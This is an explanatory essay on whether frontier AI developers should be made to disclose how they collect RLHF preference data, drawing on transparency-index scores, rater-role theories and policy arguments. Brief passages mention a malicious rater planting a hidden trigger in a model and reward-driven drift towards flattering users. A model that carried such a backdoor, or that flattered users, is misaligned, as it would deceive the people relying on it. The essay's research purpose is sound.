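# Should frontier AI developers be required to disclose how they collect preference data?

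## What preference data practices are and what is disclosed now

Preference data are records of which of two or more AI-generated answers someone judged to be better. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these records to shape a model's behaviour after it has learned to produce fluent text. The records influence, for instance, how blunt the model is and how it handles contested moral or political questions. The technique is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The people who judge the answers are raters (annotators or labellers in much of the literature), and all the raters who contributed to a dataset form its rater pool. They follow rating instructions, the written guidance on what counts as a better answer. "Preference data practices" covers how a developer chooses, instructs, pays and checks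 its raters, and how it combines and uses their judgements.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, publish little about their preference data practices. A disclosure duty would legally require them to reveal specific facts about those practices. Whether such a duty is worth having depends a good deal on which facts it covers and who gets to see them, which in turn depends on how the data are produced.

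### How developers make a preference dataset

Nobody has managed to define a good answer in a form that a computer could optimise. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats preference data as the substitute for that definition. The approach works largely because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

A preference dataset starts with prompts, the questions or requests that a user might give the model. The model then produces two or more answers to each prompt. Developers prefer to use answers from the model they are training, or a closely related one, because models phrase things differently and comparisons between another model's answers are less useful for training. Preference data therefore go out of date quickly. A developer that collects new judgements for each generation of models may use different raters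 and instructions each time, so a description of the raters behind one model may not apply to the next.

The rater reads the answers and marks a preference, usually on a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. In that work, as in others, the developer reduced each mark to a win or loss before training, so the training data did not distinguish a slight preference for A from a strong one. A win is also only relative, because both answers may be wrong and the rater picks the less wrong one.

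Small choices in this set-up can matter. Lambert mentions an open question, which he attributes to the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers. Prompt writers may favour answers that agree with them, and a model trained on those judgments drifts towards flattery. But if someone else judges the answers, long conversations become impractical to collect, because each turn has to wait until the previous answer has been judged.

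Preference data comes from users, software and AI models as well as hired raters. ChatGPT has at times shown ordinary users two answers and asked them to choose, and many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Whether companies train on these clicks or only use them to compare models varies by product. In mathematics and some other domains, software can build the pairs automatically by matching a correct answer with an incorrect one. Developers can also have a model make the comparisons, usually from written principles, which is called AI feedback. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown. A disclosure duty that covered only paid workers would therefore miss some of the data that shapes a model, and people outside the companies can't tell how much.

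Developers commonly buy human preference data from vendors such as Scale AI, which recruit and manage raters. Lambert gives the most detailed practical account available of this trade. Good vendors have more demand than they can meet, so they favour customers with large budgets or famous names, and they often discount the first batches to win customers. Buyer and vendor then agree on detailed rating instructions that cover priorities and many corner cases. In a smaller contract, worth around $500,000, the vendor might deliver data in weekly batches over six weeks. The early batches are for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard a larger proportion of them. By week four or five, the data should be visibly improving the model. Meta went through 14 such batches for Llama 2, its 2023 model. Lambert thinks companies probably spend millions of dollars on judgements that never reach a final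 model.

If buyer and vendor recalibrate as they go, the rating instructions will usually go through several versions, and a disclosure rule would have to specify which ones developers must disclose. The pool of raters a developer paid for can also differ from the pool whose judgements it kept, since the discarded batches may have come disproportionately from some raters. A headcount of everyone who took part would not show this difference.

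The developer may also know less about its raters than an outsider would assume. Lambert reports that vendors repeatedly failed to deliver what they had contracted for until the customer threatened legal or financial action, and that he has seen vendors advertise as customers companies that had never worked with them. He is one practitioner describing unnamed firms, so his account does not establish how common the problem is. It does suggest that a developer may not have verified its vendor's description of the workforce before repeating it.

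The remaining part of the process is quality checks, and the instructions to raters would reveal little about them. Raters can favour an answer because of its first few words, length or formatting, or because it agrees with what the user already believes. Some of these biases are easy to detect and correct in training, but Lambert argues that others come from the raters themselves and that developers wouldn't think to cover them in the instructions. To learn whether a dataset has these biases, a reader would need to know what the developer measured and what it did when raters disagreed.

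### How judgements become a score

The developer next trains a reward model, a model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Let r_A be the number it gives to answer A, and r_B the number for answer B. The standard assumption, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Under this formula, the chance that a rater prefers A depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A leads by one point, and about 88% when A leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices that raters made. The reward model can then score millions of answers that no person has read, and the developer uses those scores to train the main model to produce answers that score well.

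The formula treats every record the same way, whoever made it, so where raters disagree, the scores settle on a kind of average across the pool. Suppose that 80% of one group of raters prefer a blunt answer to a tactful one, while only 30% of a second group do. If the first group supplies four-fifths of the judgements, 70% of all the records favour the blunt answer (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3). The score gap that best fits a 70% win rate is the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or about 0.85 points in favour of bluntness. If the second group supplies four-fifths instead, and neither group's preferences change, only 40% of the records favour the blunt answer. The gap becomes about −0.41, and the reward model steers the main model towards tact.

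Real reward models learn from many prompts and generalise between them, so the effect of a change in the pool will rarely be this simple. The mechanism is still why the makeup of the pool appears on any list of things worth disclosing.

### What a developer could disclose, and to whom

People who argue about "disclosure" of preference data can have quite different things in mind. A developer could reveal any of the following:

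- The rating instructions, in one version or in all of them, including whatever the vendor passed on to its own workers.
- The makeup of the rater pool: how many people, in which countries, with what languages and backgrounds.
- How the developer or vendor selected, paid and checked the raters, including the rules for discarding judgements and for handling disagreement.
- The names of the data vendors.
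- The share of AI feedback in the data, together with the principles that the judging model applied.
- The judgements themselves, with or without a code that links each one to a particular (anonymous) rater.

The information a developer could disclose about its preference data varies greatly in size and sensitivity. A vendor's name is a few words, while the full set of judgements is an asset that may have cost millions of dollars and may contain information about the people who made them.

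Who receives the information is a separate choice. Public disclosure lets anyone read it, including competitors. Confidential disclosure limits it to people bound to secrecy, such as a regulator with legal power to demand documents, an auditor who checks the developer's claims, or an officially vetted researcher. A law could combine the two, for example by requiring developers to publish the rating instructions, send the vendors' names to a regulator, and let vetted researchers analyse the judgements on the developer's own computers. Objections to publishing the judgements would not apply to the other two provisions, and a reason to show an auditor the instructions does not by itself justify publishing them. Existing transparency rules, such as California's AB 2013 and the European Union's template for summaries of training content, concern training data in general.

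### What developers disclose now

Developers have described their raters in the past. The best-known example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In 2022 OpenAI reported that it had hired about 40 contractors for the work and had screened candidates partly by how well their judgements agreed with those of its own researchers. The screening bears on whose preferences the model learned, because it favoured raters who already judged answers much as the researchers did. OpenAI also released the rating instructions, which Lambert still cites as a popular example.

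Developers disclose far less about later flagship models. In the system card it published with o3 in 2025, OpenAI lists among its data sources information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) includes that clause in its *OpenAI Transparency Report* as OpenAI's answer to a question about how it acquires data. Anthropic is slightly more specific. Its 2025 system card for Claude 4, quoted in CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, mentions data from "data-labeling services and paid contractors". The passage does not name the vendors, give the number of workers, or separate preference judgements from other kinds of labelling.

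These reports are part of the most systematic survey of the field, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025). It scored 13 developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can build on) on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. The team wrote to 23 companies, and seven prepared reports on themselves. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the team compiled the report from public documents. Two team members then independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. The companies could respond before the scores became final, and their responses raised the average score by almost ten points.

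The final average in 2025 was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 but above the 37 recorded in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the three years of the index. xAI and Midjourney tied for the lowest score in 2025, with 14 each.

Both numbers are correct, but the fall from 58 does not measure a like-for-like change in behaviour, because the indicators and the list of companies both changed. Of the 100 indicators for 2025, 55 are new and only nine are unchanged, and Wan and colleagues deliberately made several stricter. Of the nine companies that appear in both years, seven scored lower and two (IBM and Writer) scored higher. This is better evidence of a decline, though the stricter indicators affect that comparison too. Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of those contacted in 2024 agreed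 to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025.

The most convincing evidence that disclosure has declined comes from specific reversals, one of which directly concerns how developers collect preference data. Meta received credit in 2024 for disclosing its instructions for creating data. It lost that credit in 2025, when its flagship model was Llama 4, for which it published no technical report.

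Three of the 100 indicators deal with human-generated data. A developer earns the first point by naming its five largest sources of new human-generated data, such as an internal team or an outside vendor, and the second by disclosing the instructions it gave each source. It earns the third by disclosing the workers' pay in currency terms, every country that is home to at least 25% of them, and any labour protections they have. These three indicators belong to a group of 12 on data acquisition, which also covers web crawling, licensed data and synthetic data. The table gives each company's total and its points in that group, converted from the percentages that Wan and colleagues report.

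| Company | Model scored | Total (of 100) | Data acquisition (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | 12 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | 7 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 11 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | 3 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 4 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | 2 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | 2 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | 4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | 2 |
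| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 18 | 0 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 | 0 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | 0 |

Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned no points in the whole group, including for human data. OpenAI earned one point, for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. Stanford CRFM gives OpenAI zero on sources of human data, instructions and workers' conditions, marking each "Not disclosed". OpenAI was among the seven companies that prepared their own reports, and it had several weeks to answer the questions, so the zeros cannot be explained by researchers overlooking a page on its website.

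The reversal over Llama 4 shows that Meta lacks at least the point for instructions. Alibaba, Amazon and DeepSeek each have two points in the group, too few to cover all three human-data indicators. Anthropic has three, but one is for listing its methods of acquiring data, so it cannot have covered all three either. Google and Writer could have earned any number of the three human-data points, given their totals. AI21 Labs missed only one point in the group. That must be the point for disclosing licensed data sources, which Wan and colleagues give to IBM alone, so AI21 Labs has full marks on human data.

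However, a developer can earn full marks without describing any raters. IBM has all 12 points, yet Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* contains no rating instructions. IBM received the point because it created no new human-generated data for the model and so had no instructions to publish. This is a fair way to score candour, and several companies gained points the same way in 2024. But it means that the index's top scorer doesn't show how a company with thousands of raters might describe them. Wan and colleagues argue that the wide spread of scores on data and computing reflects how much each company values transparency, since some manage near-perfect disclosure under the same market conditions as the rest. That inference is weaker for human data than for, say, computing power, because the top scorer had no new human data to disclose.

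The three indicators also probably require less than a serious disclosure duty would. A developer can earn the point on workers' conditions by stating that it does not know them. If it uses a vendor to manage the raters, it need only disclose what it told the vendor, not the vendor's guidance to the raters. Because of the 25% threshold, a developer whose raters were spread evenly over five countries would have no country to report. None of the three indicators covers the raters' backgrounds, the tests they passed, or what happened when they disagreed. The indicators also apply to all human-generated data, so a developer could respond to them without mentioning preference judgements.

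A developer that buys no preference judgements itself may still rely on judgements bought or collected by others. The scoring guide treats ready-made preference data as a public dataset, so the three indicators don't cover the raters who produced it. A law that borrowed the index's definitions would also leave those raters out.

Companies disclose much more about how they want their models to behave than about the human judgements they use to produce that behaviour. On average, they earned 67% of the available points for model behaviour policies, which include documents like OpenAI's Model Spec, and 31% for data acquisition. The gap is largest among the best-known developers. Anthropic earned 100% for behaviour policies and 25% for data acquisition, while OpenAI earned 75% and 8%.

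Companies now sometimes state that they are withholding information, which at least shows that the omission is deliberate. In earlier years, they often wrote nothing. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators with a stock sentence saying that the information is proprietary. Amazon acknowledged that it does not publicly disclose the information for 33 indicators, and Google did so for 30, sometimes giving a reason. For its training data and how it acquires them, Google cited the risk of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material for a model to learn from.

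The scores are for models that were flagships in May 2025, several generations ago by the industry's standards, and the same companies might score differently for their current models. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model (one whose weights anyone can download) has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them. The largest recent releases of human preference data are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference.

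He connects this scarcity to cost and difficulty. Many teams new to RLHF skip human data and rely on AI feedback or a reward model that someone else trained. Such a team could truthfully say that it has no raters and still not know whose judgements shaped its model.

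## The case for a disclosure duty: attribution, reproduction and audit

Advocates of disclosure want outsiders to be able to explain why a model favours some values over others, repeat a developer's published experiments, and check the developer's claims about whose preferences its model follows. Each task requires different information, so one can accept one of the arguments and reject the other two. Few of the researchers whose work supports these arguments have proposed a law. Most ask for openness in general terms or leave the legal form to others.

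### Explaining where a model's values came from

The attribution argument has three premises:

1. How a model handles contested questions depends partly on who rated its answers and what instructions those raters followed.
2. Very different combinations of raters and instructions can produce the same behaviour.
3. Outsiders can observe the behaviour, but they can't observe the raters or the instructions.

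If all three are true, outsiders cannot tell which combination lies behind a model's behaviour unless the developer tells them.

The second premise follows from the way a reward model learns. Suppose raters compare a cautious answer to a medical question with a bolder one, and 60% of the comparisons favour the cautious answer. The reward model fits this result best by scoring the cautious answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, points higher. Perhaps 60% of the raters prefer caution without any prompting. Or perhaps only 30% do, and a line in the rating instructions ("if in doubt, prefer the answer that refers the user to a doctor") sways 43% of the rest (0.30 + 0.43 × 0.70 = 0.60). Opinion might even be evenly split, with the developer discarding a third of the judgements that favour the bolder answer (0.50/(0.50 + 0.33) = 0.60). In every case the reward model learns the same gap and trains the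 main model towards caution equally strongly, so nobody can tell from the trained model which of these happened.

The difference matters to anyone who thinks the model is too cautious. If 60% of the raters would have preferred the cautious answer without the instruction, the developer would need different raters to get a different result. If the instruction swayed some of them, 70% would have preferred the bolder answer without it. The gap would then have been ln(0.3/0.7), about −0.85, and training would have made the model bolder. The model's caution would therefore be the developer's policy, which the developer could reverse by deleting the instruction and collecting the judgements again.

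A duty to publish instructions would narrow the range of explanations but would not always leave only one. A reader would learn that the developer had nudged its raters, but not that the nudge had changed 43% of the minds it could have changed. To measure that, someone would have to give the same comparisons to similar raters with and without the sentence. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) reported in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that there was no public research on how the framing of instructions affects raters. Coyne (2026) still lists the question as future work in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, although survey researchers have long known that small changes in wording can alter people's answers.

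The example also covers only one comparison. Real instructions apply to many prompts and may leave a recognisable pattern across them. If experiments on tracing behaviour back to training succeed, outsiders will need less help from developers.

Casper and colleagues cite two studies that found ChatGPT models more politically biased after RLHF, and write that the exact cause remains unclear. They point to OpenAI's screening of raters for InstructGPT and to the makeup of the rater pool. About half of the raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and about half were between 25 and 34 years old. OpenAI published these details in its own paper, so critics could form sensible hypotheses, but they still could not tell which was right. This case suggests that disclosure lets outsiders attempt attribution, but that identifying the cause also takes experiments.

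### The worry about steering opinion

Attribution becomes more urgent if a developer might shape a model's opinions on purpose. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that the methods developers use to make models safe would work equally well for censorship and manipulation. A developer could train a model to promote the developer's ideology by recruiting only sympathetic raters and briefing them carefully. Users would encounter the resulting opinions without knowing how the model acquired them. Many people could be affected. In a six-country survey that Ball and Hackemann cite, the share of respondents who used generative AI weekly rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

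Companies and governments have been willing to steer models, but in two documented cases they used methods other than hand-picking raters for their politics. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, xAI's chatbot, and the later changes in its behaviour apparently came from its system prompt, the hidden instructions that the model receives before each conversation. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. It's hard to know how reassuring this is, since a developer that did hand-pick its raters would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

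The Grok case counts against a narrow duty. A rule that covered only raters and their instructions would not have revealed a change to the system prompt. Ball and Hackemann also think a developer can steer a model more easily through written principles than through human judgements, because it can edit the principles without collecting new data. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny of its raters could rely more on AI feedback, so the duty would have to cover the principles too.

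They therefore want developers to release their alignment policies, methods and datasets, "at least to independent auditors", and suggest building on the disclosures to authorities that the EU's AI Act already requires. They admit that this would not help where a developer operates beyond the law's reach or where the state itself does the steering. For those cases, they propose standard tests of political bias and suppressed information that anyone could run with black-box access, which means querying a model without seeing its weights or training data. Such tests could reveal a slant even if nobody could identify who introduced it.

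### Repeating a published finding

The reproduction argument is an ordinary scientific one:

1. Other researchers should be able to repeat a published experiment before anyone relies on its result.
2. The results of preference training depend on how the developer collected and filtered the judgements.
3. Other researchers therefore need the collection procedure as well as the headline result.

There is good evidence for the second premise. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that raters' inconsistency in two RLHF datasets leaned systematically in particular directions. When they removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A team repeating such a study without knowing about the filter could reach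 the opposite verdict on nearly one prompt in five, even if neither team had made a mistake.

Published accounts of commercial models often omit details about preference data. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, found that Google's technical reports on Gemini didn't give the volume of preference data or state whether Google filtered it. Google did say that it considered diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but it is unclear whether these included preference data. Anyone trying to reproduce the work would have to guess at these details.

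A fuller description need not be very long. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India contributed to its Community Alignment dataset. A vendor recruited them and paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on education and country. The median rater completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, and nobody completed more than 249 conversations. An appendix reproduces the exact instructions, which told raters to follow their own opinion instead of an external rubric, and notes that preference data often comes from raters who are following one. If another team gave its raters a rubric, it would be measuring how well they applied it, so a different result would be weak evidence against the original finding. The dataset shows that a full account is practical to write. But its creators were doing research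 and had no flagship product to protect, so it doesn't show that a commercial developer could publish such an account with little commercial harm.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes eight principles for research that claims to make AI safer. Under them, researchers would release enough data, code and detail for others to scrutinise their work, report failures as well as successes, and submit major safety claims to hostile replication by an independent team. Navaie checked ten alignment papers, four of them on RLHF, and found none that cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. Only one met the standard for transparency. The sample is small (the 95% confidence interval for independent checks runs from 0 to 27.8%), and Navaie coded the papers alone.

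In Navaie's separate audit of eight influential papers, the four on preference learning averaged 0.75 out of 2 for transparency. One of them was OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which people now remember as a high point of openness about raters. Navaie picked the papers by hand and one person did most of the scoring, but the result is still useful evidence against the idea that developers once disclosed everything needed to replicate their work.

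Secrecy is only one reason for the missing replications. Navaie points out that researchers get little credit for repeating someone else's experiment. Collecting preference data is also expensive, and even the smaller contract that Lambert describes, at around $500,000, is beyond most university budgets. If developers published their procedures, other researchers would probably criticise them more often than repeat them, because a reader can notice, without paying for new judgements, that a developer dropped a fifth of its raters or asked raters a leading question.

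The argument from reproduction, however, applies only when a developer publishes findings about its preference data, since otherwise others have nothing to reproduce. If the law attached the duty only to published research, companies would have a new reason to publish less. This is a realistic concern, as Meta released Llama 4 without any technical report. Reproduction is a good reason to require developers to disclose procedures alongside their claims, but a weaker reason to require disclosure about every frontier model.

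Navaie's code offers four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with sensitive parts removed, controlled access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. Anyone who withholds material would have to record publicly what kinds they had withheld and when they would reconsider. Navaie compares this with the drug industry, where companies keep manufacturing routes secret but publish trial protocols and data on side effects. In preference training, the closest equivalent to a trial protocol is the rating instructions and the rules for discarding judgements.

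### Checking claims about "human preferences"

The audit argument concerns what developers say about their models. Google, for example, said of Gemini that it trained its reward models to "align with human preferences as closely as possible". The argument runs:

1. People disagree, so a model can match one group's preferences while going against another's.
2. A claim that a model is aligned with human preferences is therefore too vague to check until someone specifies which humans, and how the developer learned what they preferred.
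3. Developers rarely publish that information.
4. Outsiders therefore cannot check the claim.

Ghafouri and colleagues raise another problem that describing the rater pool would not solve. People often answer questions without holding a real opinion, or form a preference on the spot from cues in the question. The researchers place raters' responses on a spectrum from "non-attitudes", which carry no information about what someone values, to genuine preferences. A developer could recruit a perfectly representative pool and still collect many non-attitudes, so an auditor would want evidence of how consistent the raters were as well as who they were.

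The raters' role also matters. Coyne distinguishes three roles, and the claim that a model follows human judgement means something different for each.

In the first role, which he calls extension, raters extend the system designers' beliefs or preferences to new cases that the designers lack the time or resources to judge themselves. The rater tries to answer as the designers would, so the designers have no reason to keep an answer they think is wrong.

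Raters may instead supply evidence, in which case designers would be irrational to ignore judgements they disagree with. Coyne distinguishes evidence about facts, such as whether an answer is true, from evidence about what a community believes or prefers, such as whether its members would find an answer offensive.

Finally, raters may have authority, meaning that their judgements give designers a reason to act because of who the raters are, whether or not the judgements are correct. Coyne compares a pool of such raters to a "mini-legislature". He thinks the pool would have to be a random or representative selection of the population, and the developer would probably have to consent to be guided by it, since being hired as a rater doesn't by itself give anyone authority.

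The table sets out what Coyne thinks each role requires.

| Role of the raters | Whom the developer should choose | Checks that suit the role |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Agreement with the designers' own answers, or among raters |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement among raters |
| Evidence about a community's preferences | A representative pool, or people who know the community's views well | Neither kind of agreement, since disagreement is part of what the developer wants to learn |
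| Authority | A random, representative pool | Neither kind of agreement, since raters are setting the standard |

The facts an auditor needs depend on the raters' role. If raters extend the designers' views, an auditor learns fairly little from their nationality and a great deal from the rating instructions and the designers' model answers. If raters are supposed to represent the public, the makeup of the pool and any rule that removed people for disagreeing become central. A uniform form that asked every developer for its raters' age and country would collect essential information about some models and irrelevant information about others.

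Coyne's reading of two papers from 2022 shows how an outsider can use such facts. OpenAI wrote that InstructGPT was "aligning to our preferences", meaning the researchers' preferences. It marked down candidate raters who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time, and researchers answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. These practices fit extension. Anthropic mostly let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement, which fits evidence. But it also ran a channel for discussing hard cases, which Coyne thinks diluted the raters' independence, though perhaps unavoidably. He could compare the two companies because both had published their methods. The short passages about human data in the 2025 system cards for o3 and Claude 4 would not support such a comparison.

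Coyne is most worried about a mismatch between what a developer says about its raters and what it does with them. For example, a company might say its model reflects the public's values but drop raters who disagree with its staff. The company keeps control while appearing to have shared it, and when the model causes harm, the public seems partly responsible. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering". Detecting it requires comparing the public claim with the selection rules, the instructions and the method of combining judgements. I think this is a better reason for a disclosure duty than the vagueness of "human preferences" alone, because a developer could avoid vagueness by making no claim at all.

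Coyne also recommends giving raters different roles for different qualities. He would let designers decide whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, have experts or other informed people judge whether a medication dose is correct, and give a representative body authority over whether the model takes sides in political controversies. A single statement about "our raters" could therefore be accurate for tone but misleading for politics. Coyne is advising designers and does not propose a legal duty, but a duty based on his reasoning would require developers to state the raters' role for each kind of judgement.

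### What a duty might cover

The most specific list of facts worth disclosing comes from Casper and colleagues, who match each item with the risks it could reveal. Five items concern human feedback:

- **Pretraining.** This is the earlier stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. A description of the process and its data could expose biases that were present before any rater saw an answer.
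- **How the developer selected and trained its raters.** This could show that raters were malicious, unrepresentative or not up to the task. A malicious rater might favour harmful answers whenever a certain phrase appears and so plant a hidden trigger in the model, though nobody knows how feasible this is. Competence is a more familiar problem. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.
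- **How it chose the examples that raters judged.** Readers could see whether the examples were representative and included enough attempts to make the model misbehave. If they came from users of a public product, the developer should also explain how it guarded against people planting harmful data.
- **The type of feedback.** A choice between two answers carries less information than a detailed rating, and the developer may have collected too little to learn what people wanted.
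- **Quality checks and consistency between raters.** Raters who earn money per item have a reason to cut corners, and this item would show whether the developer had effective controls.

High consistency would not prove that the judgements were good. Casper and colleagues note that raters can share the same mistake, for example by favouring evasive answers when asked to find text that breaks no rules.

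The list continues with the formula used to train the reward model, including whether it treats disagreement as noise, and the results of tests on the reward model and the finished system. It ends with audits, expected failures and monitoring plans. Much of this goes well beyond preference data practices.

Casper and colleagues' list has no separate entry for rating instructions, which is surprising because elsewhere they call the choice of instructions "a second layer of arbitrary choice". The training of raters could be read to include instructions, but a law would need to include them explicitly. In the example of the cautious medical answer, a developer could describe its raters and quality checks in detail and still omit the sentence that reversed the result. The list is for companies that use RLHF in high-stakes or safety-critical applications. Casper and colleagues accept disclosure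 to "the public and/or auditors" and leave specific policies to later work.

### Why advocates don't rely on voluntary reports

Navaie describes voluntary disclosure as a coordination problem, because documentation and outside checks take time, and a company that accepts them while its competitors do not may fall behind in funding, hiring and market position. As an invented example, suppose there are two developers, and a developer that discloses loses 2 units in time and effort, but each disclosure gives both developers 1.5 units of benefit through public trust and shared lessons. If both disclose, each gains 1 unit (1.5 + 1.5 − 2). If only one discloses, it loses 0.5 units and its rival gains 1.5. Each developer does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so neither discloses, even though both would be better off if both did. A legal duty would require both to disclose.

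Not all companies face those payoffs. AI21 Labs earned full marks for human data in the 2025 transparency index without a law specifically about raters, and OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily publish behaviour specifications. So it is too strong to say that no firm gains by disclosing alone. The claim is more plausible for the leading developers' preference data, where disclosure is scarce and Meta has stopped publishing information of a kind it once disclosed.

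Navaie also does not recommend a top-down mandate, arguing that regulators move too slowly. Navaie proposes starting with conferences that make disclosure a condition of acceptance and funders that pay for independent checks, and writing similar requirements into technical standards, regulatory codes and government purchasing rules. Conferences and funders have little influence over a company that finances its own research and doesn't submit it for publication. For those companies, the coordination argument supports a law more strongly than Navaie does.

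### How much disclosure would cost

A disclosure duty could still be a bad idea if it seriously damaged privacy, security or competition. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, argue that transparency could increase considerably before those trade-offs begin. The report, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested after vetoing an AI safety bill, takes no position on particular legislation.

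Its central claim is that the industry is not at the "Pareto frontier", the point at which nobody can improve one thing without making another worse. On this view, AI companies' norms are so immature that the companies could reveal more with little or no harm to other interests.

The report argues that companies already produce much of the information for internal use, so sharing it costs less than creating it. It adds that companies can publish facts their competitors already know with little commercial harm, and can give more sensitive facts to a government that keeps them secure. Public comparison might also reward careful companies and create a "race to the top". Bommasani and colleagues favour public disclosure in many cases because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice harm.

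These arguments are general, and the authors state their belief about the Pareto frontier without measuring the costs for preference data. They include "paying for human labor" among the ways of acquiring data that deserve more transparency. But the benefits they list for that category concern competition, safety, security and copyright, and they don't discuss whose values a model learns.

Their reasoning supports some parts of a disclosure duty much better than others. Rating instructions already exist as documents, and a developer could summarise its rater pool without naming anyone. Publishing either would take little clerical work, although outsiders don't know how much of the content competitors have already learned. Disclosing the judgements themselves is harder to defend on these grounds. Bommasani and colleagues accept that privacy could become a problem when disclosure extends to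 a company's internal training data, which is what a full set of preference records is.

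## The case for leaving disclosure to developers

OpenAI described the raters behind InstructGPT in some detail in 2022, but it stopped doing so when it released a far more capable model a year later. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI wrote that it had used RLHF but would give no further details of how it built its datasets or trained the model, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". It planned to share more with some outside parties, who would advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness. OpenAI accepted that openness had value but kept the decision about what to disclose, and opponents of a disclosure duty want developers to keep that discretion.

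### What developers have said

OpenAI described one group of raters in its GPT-4 report. To compare the new model with GPT-3.5, it showed human labellers both models' answers to 5,214 prompts, in random order and without identifying the models, and asked them to judge whether each answer was what the user would have wanted. The labellers preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of the prompts. The description takes up only a footnote and supports a claim that OpenAI wanted readers to believe. However, these raters were testing a finished model, and OpenAI withheld details including how it trained that model.

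In a 2025 filing on the US government's AI action plan, Google urged the government to resist broad disclosure rules that could reveal trade secrets, let competitors duplicate products, or show adversaries how to get around a model's safeguards, according to a second-hand account, All Global News' *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal*. That December, an OpenAI representative urged California lawmakers not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reported. xAI sued to have California's training-data law, AB 2013, declared unconstitutional, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert.

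More often, developers give no reason for leaving out details. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which the company prepared under the EU's AI Act, contains the phrase "OpenAI and our vendors create data" and one example, work by experienced professionals on realistic office tasks. It doesn't name the vendors, describe any raters or explain the omissions. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, its filing under AB 2013, reuses the o3 system card's clause about human trainers and researchers and also doesn't explain why it gives no further detail.

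Some developers support legal duties. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposes a law that would make the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their safety tests. They could redact trade secrets, but PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that they would have to identify and justify each redaction. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* suggests a body that would verify companies' security practices before they release frontier models. Neither proposal is aimed at preference data.

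People can defend secrecy about preference data on four specific grounds:

- Competitors could copy rating instructions and selection methods that a developer had spent heavily to refine.
- A contract with a data vendor may forbid the developer to name the vendor or describe its workforce.
- Details about a small rater pool could allow readers to identify individual raters.
- Anyone who knew who the raters were, or what they had been told to reward, could try to bribe, pressure or infiltrate them.

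Developers openly cite competition as a reason for not disclosing. OpenAI did so for GPT-4, and Anthropic's standard answer in the 2025 transparency index was that the information is proprietary. Google's concern about data poisoning resembles the fear that raters could be manipulated, although Google raised it about training data in general. OpenAI cites neither vendor contracts nor workers' privacy in the GPT-4 report or the Astra summary. Bommasani and colleagues raise the privacy concern when they warn about disclosing internal training data, and the problem with contracts is easy to infer from the trade that Lambert describes.

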